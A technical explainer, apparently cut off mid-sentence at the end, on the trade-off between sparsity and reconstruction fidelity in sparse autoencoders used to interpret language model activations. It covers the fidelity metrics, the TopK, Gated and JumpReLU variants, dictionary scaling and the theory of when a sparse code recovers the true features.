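# The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction fidelity in sparse autoencoders

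## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its sparsity and fidelity are measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to describe the internal state of a larger one. When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers called an activation. An SAE approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents something a person can recognise. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one direction for Arabic script and another for DNA sequences. The weighted sum is almost never an exact copy of the activation. Limiting an SAE to fewer directions per token makes the description shorter and usually easier to read, but makes the copy less accurate.

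### Why researchers want a sparse code

A single neuron, which is one number in the activation vector, is usually a poor unit for interpreting a language model's activations, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

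The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is some property of the input that the network encodes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that if features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, but with some interference, since one active feature looks like many others being faintly active. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

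Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a network small enough to visualize fully. They trained it to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

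Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires for two. This doesn't undermine the case for SAEs because, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a faithful, sparse and readable description of activations would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

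Finding the feature directions looks hard because it means recovering thousands of feature values from a vector of a few hundred numbers, and infinitely many answers fit. Only the requirement that most of the values be zero narrows them down. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats the task as sparse dictionary learning, which dates back to Olshausen and Field (1997). Classical algorithms for it are slow, so Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced them with a single matrix multiplication followed by a rule that keeps only the largest results. Bricken and colleagues had another reason to prefer a fast, simple method, since a powerful solver might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

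### The encoder, the decoder and the two ways to set sparsity

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x, with n numbers, into a code z with M numbers, where M is usually much larger than n. The decoder turns the code back into a vector x̂ of the original size:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i d_i$$

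ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry zᵢ of the code is a latent, and the matching column dᵢ of the decoder matrix is that latent's direction. A latent at zero adds nothing to the sum. Bricken and colleagues used activations of 512 numbers and codes of 512 to 131,072 latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Many papers call the latents "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, distinguish the two terms because it is an open question whether any given latent matches something the model represents.

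The original training loss has one term for fidelity and one for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by a coefficient λ. Penalising the number of non-zero latents would be more direct, but training works by following slopes, and a count has none. Moving a latent from 3 to 2, for example, leaves the count unchanged. The L1 penalty has a slope, but it also pulls the active latents below their accurate values, a bias known as shrinkage. Training could also lower the penalty just by making every latent tiny and every direction long, so researchers fix the directions at length one.

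The other way to set sparsity is TopK, which Gao and colleagues took over from Makhzani and Frey. The encoder computes all its values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

With k = 2, the values 3.1, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2 become 3.1, 1.4, 0 and 0. The loss is then only the squared distance. With an L1 penalty, a researcher chooses λ and learns how many latents are active only after training, whereas TopK fixes the number beforehand. This number is the same for a comma as for a dense technical term, though newer activation functions let it vary between inputs. Both approaches remain in use. *Mind the Tail* (2026), for example, trains L1-penalised and TopK SAEs side by side on an image model.

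### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of non-zero latents per input:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert z(x) \rVert_0$$

For a TopK SAE, L0 equals k. A lower L0 means a sparser code. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range. With an L0 of 50 and a dictionary of 65,000 latents, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token.

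On the fidelity side, the simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared distance averaged over many activations:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The raw number is hard to compare, because activations in different parts of a model can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation μ:

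$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

An SAE that always returns the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The fraction on the right is the variance unexplained, which some papers report as normalised MSE. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this formula, but definitions vary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in each dimension, so a constant offset in the reconstruction does not affect the score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, without squaring either or subtracting the mean. A ratio of 0.3 there means that the squared error is 9% of the activation's squared length. Figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the formulas.

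### Splicing and loss recovered

None of these numbers measures whether the lost part of the activation mattered to the model. To test this, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on it. They then measure how well the model predicts the next token using cross-entropy loss (CE), the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, in nats. The simplest result is the increase in loss, which is the spliced model's loss minus the clean (unmodified) model's loss.

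Many papers convert the rise into a percentage, loss recovered. The conversion needs a worst case, and the customary one is zero ablation, in which researchers replace the activation with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{spliced}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

As Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, an SAE that always outputs zeros gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%.

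Loss recovered can overstate an SAE's fidelity because it depends as much on how much zero ablation harms the model as on how good the reconstruction is. If the clean loss is 3.0 nats, the loss under zero ablation is 12.0, and the loss with the SAE spliced in is 3.2, then loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/9.0, or 97.8%. Yet the 0.2-nat rise in loss means the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by about 18%. A much worse SAE, with a spliced loss of 4.0, would still score 89%. If zero ablation had raised the loss only to 5.0, the original 0.2-nat rise would give a score of 90%.

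This is a practical problem for the activations that researchers study most, those of the residual stream, because zeroing them wrecks the model's predictions. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output and which all later layers take as input. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% by this measure on GPT-4. A more informative figure is their estimate that a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute would match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in.

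The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their main SAE is not comparable with the 98.2%, because they measured it on the MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) of a one-layer model, where zeroing the block leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. They also advised taking the number "with a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected a long tail of rare features, so that recovering each further point of loss would take more latents than the last. Lieberum and colleagues use the rise in loss itself as their main measure, as do McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. *Aligned Training* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, among others, still use loss recovered against zero ablation.

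### How to read a trade-off curve

Each SAE gives one point on a plot of error against L0. To get a curve, researchers train a series of SAEs with the same dictionary size but different values of λ or k. The error may be the unexplained variance or the rise in loss after splicing. In both cases, the best results are at the bottom left, where few latents are active and the error is small. If the vertical axis shows loss recovered instead, the best results are at the top left.

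Comparing two training methods requires comparing their curves of reconstruction error against L0. Suppose method A leaves 20% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 40, and method B leaves 20% at an L0 of 80. A is better at that level of error. If B had left 15% unexplained, those two points wouldn't be enough to tell which method is better, because A might also reach 15% at an L0 of 80.

Dictionary size has to match too, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach, as Gao and colleagues point out. In their limiting case, an infinitely large dictionary could contain a direction for every possible activation. One active latent would then reconstruct any activation perfectly, but we would learn nothing from the code about how the model organises its information. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point and call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

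### What sparsity can damage

A tight limit on the number of active latents can make the reconstructed activation less accurate, worsen the model's behaviour when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, or reduce performance on a task that uses the latent activations directly. These measures do not always change together.

Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs trained at different places in the same models. The unexplained variance was roughly the same everywhere, but the loss rose consistently more for the residual stream than for the outputs of attention or MLP layers. They conjecture that this is because any single layer's output is a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in what later layers receive, while an error in the residual stream reaches all of them in full.

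Some tests use the code directly, without the decoder. In sparse probing, for example, researchers pick the latent that best separates positive from negative reviews and test how well a simple classifier does with that latent alone. Allowing more active latents (a higher k) does not always improve results on such tests. Makhzani and Frey trained on images of handwritten digits and found that k = 100 gave fragments of strokes too primitive for a simple classifier, k = 40 gave longer and more useful strokes, and k = 10 was too sparse. Gao and colleagues saw probing results on GPT-2 improve and then decline as k rose. Reconstruction error generally keeps falling as k rises over a similar range.

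Tasks of this sort matter most for embedding models, which turn an image or a text into a single vector for search and classification. The SAE encodes this vector. When training the SAE, developers may add a contrastive loss, which compares the codes of different inputs. It uses positive pairs, such as two crops of the same photograph or a question and the passage that answers it. For each input in a batch, the loss is low when its code is much more similar to its partner's code than to the codes of the other inputs. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), which trains a TopK SAE on the outputs of a frozen embedding model with both a reconstruction loss and a contrastive loss. The paper evaluates CSR by nearest-neighbour accuracy, the share of images that have the same label as the image with the closest code. The contrastive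 loss does not compare the code with the original vector, so it can be low even if the code drops everything that does not help to tell inputs apart, whereas a reconstruction loss rises with whatever the code drops.

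## Why fewer active latents mean more reconstruction error, and what reduces it

A code with fewer active latents has to drop more of the activation, and no method avoids the resulting error. Early SAEs also had considerable error from other causes, which researchers have since reduced by enlarging the dictionary and changing how the encoder chooses which latents are active and how strongly they activate.

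### Omission

Suppose an activation is the sum of three features of sizes 3, 2 and 1 along perpendicular unit vectors. The squared error is then the sum of the squared errors in each direction. With k = 3 the code can be exact, so the error is 0. With k = 2 the best code drops the smallest feature, for an error of 1² = 1. With k = 1 it also drops the middle one, for an error of 2² + 1² = 5. With no active latents, the error is the activation's full squared length, 3² + 2² + 1² = 14, so two latents leave 7% of it unexplained and one leaves 36%.

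The best code uses the largest features first, so each additional latent removes less error than the last (9, then 4, then 1). Error curves from real models have the same shape. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) evaluated public SAEs for layer 8 of Pythia-160m, a small language model whose activations have 768 numbers. With TopK and 16,384 latents, the squared error (multiplied by 100, as in all the Pythia figures below) fell from 2.63 at k = 20 to 2.08 at k = 40, or about 0.028 per extra latent. Between k = 320 and k = 640, it fell from 0.52 to 0.15, or about 0.001 per extra latent.

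Features in superposition are not quite perpendicular, which reduces the error from dropping one. Take an activation 2d₁ + 1d₂ in which the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. If the code may use only d₁, the best coefficient is 2.5 rather than 2, because d₁ can account for part of d₂. This lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.75. But the latent for d₁ no longer shows the true size of its feature, and under a very low limit on L0, this kind of substitution can blend features together in the dictionary itself.

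### Shrinkage and the three kinds of gate

The L1 penalty adds error that the limit on active latents does not require. Take the same activation with sizes 3, 2 and 1, and choose the code that minimises the squared error plus 2 times the L1 norm. For a feature of size a, the best latent value z minimises (a − z)² + 2z, which happens at z = a − 1, or at zero if a is less than 1. The code is therefore 2, 1 and 0. Two latents are active, but the error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, whereas the best code with two latents has an error of 1. The difference is shrinkage. For a general penalty coefficient λ, the best value is

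$$z = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2)$$

so a stronger penalty makes the code sparser only by shrinking the surviving latents further. At λ = 4 the code is 1, 0, 0 and the error is 9, against 5 for the best code with one latent.

Rescaling the latents after training does not fully repair this. In the example, the first latent needs a factor of 1.5 and the second a factor of 2, and the right factor for each latent also changes from input to input with the size of its feature. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, adds that the penalty may also have pushed the encoder and decoder towards worse directions, which rescaling cannot correct.

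They trace the problem to the encoder's double job. It decides which latents are active, and for that it needs a sparsity penalty. It also estimates how large the active ones are, and there the penalty only introduces a bias. Their Gated SAE computes the two separately:

$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

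The bracket equals 1 for each latent whose gate value is positive and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the running example, the gate might compute the shrunken values 2, 1 and 0, which turn the first two latents on and the third off. The magnitude part computes 3, 2 and 1, so the product is 3, 2 and 0, with an error of 1.

The gate outputs either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate values before the step function. They also add a loss term that measures how well the decoder reconstructs the activation from those values alone, which trains the gate to open for features that matter to the reconstruction. Because the L1 penalty shrinks the values, this term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that they cannot distort the dictionary. To save parameters, the gate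 and the part that computes magnitudes share encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias.

The extra term makes each training step use about 50% more compute, so *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs whose dictionaries were 50% larger. On three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. Their reconstructions were also nearly unbiased in length, while the ReLU SAEs' reconstructions were too short, increasingly so at higher λ. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from found latents from the two kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

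A Gated encoder with shared directions is equivalent to one linear layer followed by a jump. The JumpReLU SAE, which the same group introduced later in 2024, uses the jump directly. Each latent has a learned threshold θ. Its pre-activation (its value before the activation function) stays unchanged if it exceeds θ and becomes zero otherwise. With thresholds of 1.5, the values 3, 2 and 1 become 3, 2 and 0. A plain ReLU with the same weights would need a bias of −1 or lower to turn the 1 into 0, which would also reduce the 3 and the 2.

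The JumpReLU loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their sizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

If λ is 2, each active latent adds 2 to the loss, whatever its value. Keeping the feature of size 2 lowers the total loss because it reduces squared error by 4, while keeping the feature of size 1 raises it because the reduction is only 1. Shrinking an active latent does not lower the penalty. However, a count has no slope, which is why researchers turned to the L1 penalty in the first place. McDougall and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the real jump when computing the code but substitutes an approximate slope near the threshold when updating θ. They also replace the penalty with one that grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, so they can choose an L0 in advance,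 as with TopK.

TopK separates choosing which latents are active from setting their values. It keeps the k largest pre-activations, and the loss has no sparsity penalty to shrink them. With k = 2, the example again gives 3, 2, 0.

Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a better trade-off between error and L0 than ReLU and a comparable one to Gated. In evaluations by Yin and colleagues on Pythia-160m, with 4,096 latents, a JumpReLU SAE had an error of 1.98 at an L0 of 75 and a TopK SAE had an error of 1.91 at 80, while a ReLU SAE needed an L0 of 224 to reach 1.98. JumpReLU and TopK differ little. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU was slightly ahead, with an error of 2.00 at an L0 of 84 against TopK's 2.07 at 80 (the two models' errors are in different units).

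Yin and colleagues also tested the effect of the activation function. They started from a trained ReLU SAE with an L0 of 122 and an error of 2.60. Further training with the ReLU reduced the error only to 2.54. Replacing the ReLU with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which adds 20 parameters to the whole SAE, reduced it to 1.69 at almost the same L0. During training, the new function developed a smooth jump at zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU. Some of the gain may have come from reviving dead latents, since the share of latents that were ever active rose from 76% to almost 100%. The same treatment reduced the error much less in SAEs that already had a gate, from 1.34 to 1.31 for a JumpReLU SAE and from 1.30 to 1.24 for a TopK SAE.

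### A fixed k for inputs of unequal complexity

TopK allows every input the same number of active latents, which wastes some on inputs that need fewer. Suppose one activation has a single feature of size 3 and another has features of sizes 3, 2 and 1. With k = 2, the first needs only one of its two latents, while the second loses its smallest feature, for an error of 1. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, instead keeps the N × k largest values across a batch of N inputs. Here it keeps all four values, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the error is 0 at the same average of two latents per input. Because an input's code then depends on what else is in its batch, users replace the ranking with a fixed threshold after training. JumpReLU uses thresholds during training too, so the number of active latents can vary from input to input.

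Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set k for each input from an estimate of how complex the text is. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to score 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to predict the score c from the activation. The SAE converts the score into a number of latents:

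$$k(x) = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(\tilde{c} - 0.5)}}$$

Here c̃ is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s sets how sharply k rises with it. With the paper's limits of 20 and 320 on k, a passage with a mid-range score gets 170 latents. Training first fits the probe, then the SAE with the probe frozen, then both together, with a penalty that keeps the probe close to its original weights.

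Yao and colleagues report that their SAE has lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity than seven alternatives, including TopK, BatchTopK and Gated SAEs. They tested it on language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents, but did not compare it with JumpReLU. Their main experiments used only the last token of each passage, so the size of the advantage may be different for SAEs trained on every token, as most are.

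A complexity score also may not be the right guide for choosing k. A passage that is hard to read need not produce an activation with many features, and the probe predicts the scores only roughly (on Pythia-70M, its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with them). BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't need complexity labels because they use the sizes of the pre-activations. Adapting k is better supported than any particular method of doing it.

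### The limits of a one-step encoder

For a given dictionary, finding the best sparse code for an activation is a search problem. Classical sparse coding searches separately for each input, improving the code over many steps. An SAE amortises the search by training an encoder to compute each input's code in a single step. The accuracy lost by not searching for each input separately is called the amortisation gap.

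An encoder can pick the right latents and still reconstruct the activation poorly. For example, three feature directions of length one can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with an encoder that measures how far the activation points along each. If only the first feature is active, with size 1, the three pre-activations are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into the correct code, 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are both active with size 1, each subtracts ½ from the other, and the code is ½, ½, 0. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be, which leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code but make the previous one twice as large as it should be. An iterative method can handle both inputs, because it can compute what the first attempt left over, add to both latents, and repeat until the code reaches 1, 1, 0.

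O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this happens whenever features outnumber dimensions. Suppose there are N features, at least two of which can be active at once, and the activation has M numbers, with M smaller than N. Their proof shows that no single linear layer followed by a ReLU can recover every possible code:

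1. Take N inputs, each with a different single feature active, and write the encoder's pre-activations as an N × N table. Every row comes from an activation with M numbers through a linear map, so the table has rank M at most.
2. For the codes to be right, each diagonal entry must equal the size of the active feature, and every other entry must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes it.
3. Now activate two features together. A linear map adds their rows, so the first latent receives its own correct value plus whatever the second feature contributes to it. The sum is correct only if that contribution is exactly zero.
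4. The same holds for every pair, so all entries off the diagonal are zero. A diagonal table with no zeros on its diagonal has rank N, which contradicts the first step.

The paper proves this for ReLU, but the argument seems to apply to TopK and JumpReLU too, because its third step requires only that active values pass through unchanged. This worst-case result rules out an encoder that is right about every sparse code, but it does not establish how large the typical error is.

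To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues made artificial data whose true features and codes were known. In the basic version, each data point combined 3 of 16 features in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered features. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's single layer. When they supplied the true dictionary and trained only the encoder, the best results came from starting with the SAE's code and improving it step by step for each input. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the SAE. A larger test of the encoders, with 20 of 1,000 features active in 200 dimensions, gave a slightly wider gap. In these tests, a weak encoder harmed reconstruction less than it harmed feature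 identification, since sparse coding's reconstruction error was only slightly lower than the SAE's at each L0.

The results from a real model are less clear. On layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents, the SAE had a normalised error of 0.061 at an L0 of about 36. An encoder with one hidden layer had both a lower error, 0.055, and a lower L0, about 31. The iterative method had a higher error, 0.070, but an effective L0 of only about 19, so the comparison does not show whether its trade-off is better or worse than the others'. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised the iterative method for this scale. They used an L1 penalty for all three methods and left TopK and JumpReLU for later work.

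Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple because they feared a stronger one would recover features the model itself cannot access. In the GPT-2 test, the latents from the encoder with a hidden layer were easier to explain. GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent, and a second copy used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the plain SAE. This only partly addresses the concern, because a latent can be easy to describe without being something the model uses.

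### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary offers more directions to choose from, so the same number of latents can fit an activation more closely. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula for the normalised error as a function of the number of latents n and the number active, k. With their coefficients put in, it reads

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

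The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. For dictionaries of more than about 500 latents, it also shrinks as k grows, because the exponent of n outweighs the factor k^0.26. At k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.51 for 16,384 latents and 0.45 for 65,536. Doubling k to 64 with the smaller dictionary gives 0.47, so in this range quadrupling the dictionary size reduces the error slightly more than doubling the number of active latents.

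The second term, called the irreducible term, does not depend on n. It is the error the formula predicts for an unlimited dictionary, and it is 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128. Gao and colleagues did not at first expect to need it, but the formula fitted much better with it. One possible reason they give is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which no moderate number of directions can capture. The term is better read as the part of the error that hardly changed over the sizes they tried than as a true minimum, since an infinitely large dictionary would bring the error to zero even at k = 1. They also restrict the formula to small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

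Even the first term, which does shrink, falls slowly as the dictionary grows. At k = 32, each fourfold enlargement removes about a fifth of it, and halving it takes a dictionary about 71 times as large. At k = 128, halving it takes a dictionary about 23 times as large, because the exponent of n grows with k. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.65. If computation per token grows in proportion to n, a dictionary four times as large takes about ten times the computation to train. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

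The TopK SAEs that Yin and colleagues evaluated show the diminishing returns. The table gives these SAEs' squared errors at three dictionary sizes. The errors are in different units for the two models, so they can be compared only within a model.

| k | Pythia-160m, 4,096 latents | 16,384 | 65,536 | Gemma-2-2B, 4,096 latents | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.11 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.35 | 2.12 |
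| 80 | 1.91 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| 160 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.71 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| 320 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 640 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

At k = 80 on Pythia-160m, the first enlargement reduced the error by 17% and the second by 11%. On Gemma-2-2B, the reductions were 19% and 15%. The second enlargement probably helped less because some features are much more common than others. The first few thousand latents cover the common features, and later latents cover rare ones that contribute little to the average error.

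Dead latents also explain some of the pattern. In the largest Pythia dictionary at k = 80, only 80% of the latents were ever active during the evaluation, so the second enlargement added fewer working latents than its size suggests. At k = 640, under 3% were ever active, or about 1,700 of 65,536. Enlarging the dictionary did not help there, partly because 640 latents are nearly as many as the activation's 768 dimensions.

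TopK is prone to dead latents because a latent outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. In tests without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out responding to its own decoder direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

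Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released in December 2025, covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The standard SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with up to a million latents and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. On the 1-billion-parameter model, McDougall and colleagues found that both a higher L0 and a larger dictionary improved fidelity, with no significant effect on how well an automated system could explain the latents.

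He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a similar collection from June 2026 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they trained JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at target L0s of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 had only a limited effect on the variance explained, though it generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions when the SAE was spliced in. This seems to conflict with the table above, where going from k = 80 to k = 160 removed between 17% and 32% of the error. Part of the difference may come from measuring variance explained instead of error removed. If an SAE already explains 90% of the variance, removing 30% of its error raises that only to 93%, which looks like a small change on a plot of variance explained.

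In the Qwen3 collection, larger dictionaries also sometimes did worse. For attention layer outputs, the SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0, and at layer 2 they explained unusually little variance. A larger dictionary can always contain the smaller one and leave the rest unused, so its lowest possible error cannot be higher, and the worse results must come from training. He et al. suggest that the extra latents split stable features into less consistent pieces and make optimisation harder.

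### When a sparse code recovers the true features

A low reconstruction error shows that the code reproduces the activation, but the latents may not correspond to the features that produced it, because different combinations of directions can add up to the same vector. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which only one sufficiently sparse combination exists.

Donoho and Elad (2003) gave the classic condition for a sparse code to be unique. It uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. An activation can have at most one exact code with fewer than spark/2 active latents. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of fewer than spark directions that adds up to zero, which the definition of spark rules out. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, because any two are independent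 but all three add up to zero, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent.

Spark is hard to compute for a large dictionary, so Donoho and Elad also gave a version that uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions:

$$\lVert z \rVert_0 < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Under this condition, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest. But the condition is demanding. Even if 16,384 directions were spread as evenly as possible in 768 dimensions, their coherence would be at least 0.035, so the guarantee would cover at most 14 active latents, whereas SAEs for language models typically use 20 to 200.

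Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, allow more active features. O'Neill and colleagues explain that for dictionaries with suitable properties, such as random ones, recovery is possible with high probability when the number of dimensions M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K), where K is the number of active features and N the total. For 16,384 features, K log(N/K) is about 290 when 50 are active and about 880 when 200 are. These figures leave out the constant, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that recovery in 768 dimensions may be feasible at the lower end of the usual range of active features and doubtful at the top. All these results assume a known dictionary, no noise and a method that searches for the best code, whereas an SAE has to learn its dictionary from data and encode each activation in one step.

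*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified SAE that learns its dictionary, has no biases and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. The paper assumes that each true feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and that no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity. As S approaches 1, the SAE that minimises the reconstruction loss recovers the true features exactly, because an activation almost never contains more than one feature and so features almost never interfere with each other. If the SAE has as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

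For less sparse features, they show that recovery generally fails even in the best solution. In one of their examples, three features have sizes 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions, so they largely cancel, leaving 0.2 in the direction of the second. The SAE's code of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it misses the third feature and makes the first look strongest. A better encoder would not help, because the activation is identical to one with a second feature of size 0.2 and no third feature.

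Activations that need dozens of latents are far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees recovery. Recovery may still be possible, because in hundreds of dimensions most pairs of features interfere much less than in these small examples, and SAEs in practice have biases or thresholds that can suppress weak interference. Cui and colleagues propose giving up equal weighting of reconstruction errors in the loss, and counting errors less in the dimensions of the activation that mix more features. In their experiments, this made the latents easier to interpret.

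## What reconstruction error does to the model's behaviour

Squared error measures the size of a reconstruction error but ignores its direction. Later layers respond strongly to changes in the activation along some directions and hardly at all along others, so two reconstructions with equal squared error can harm the model's predictions by very different amounts.

### How an error passes through later layers

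Suppose an SAE replaces a residual-stream activation x with x̂ = x − e. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum w · x of the activation's entries, so the error changes its input by −w · e. Two reconstructions with the same squared error can therefore change the input by different amounts. If w is (10, 0.1), an error with squared length 1 changes the input by 10 when it lies along the first axis, but by only 0.1 when it lies along the second.

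When a reconstruction error changes a neuron's output, that change is added to the residual stream alongside the original error, and attention carries part of both to later tokens. Some errors shrink as they pass through the model. Most language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer, so a reconstruction that has the right direction but is 5% too short gives the next layer the same input as the original. Other errors grow, for example when a small change pushes a neuron across its threshold.

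For a small error, the change in the prediction loss is approximately

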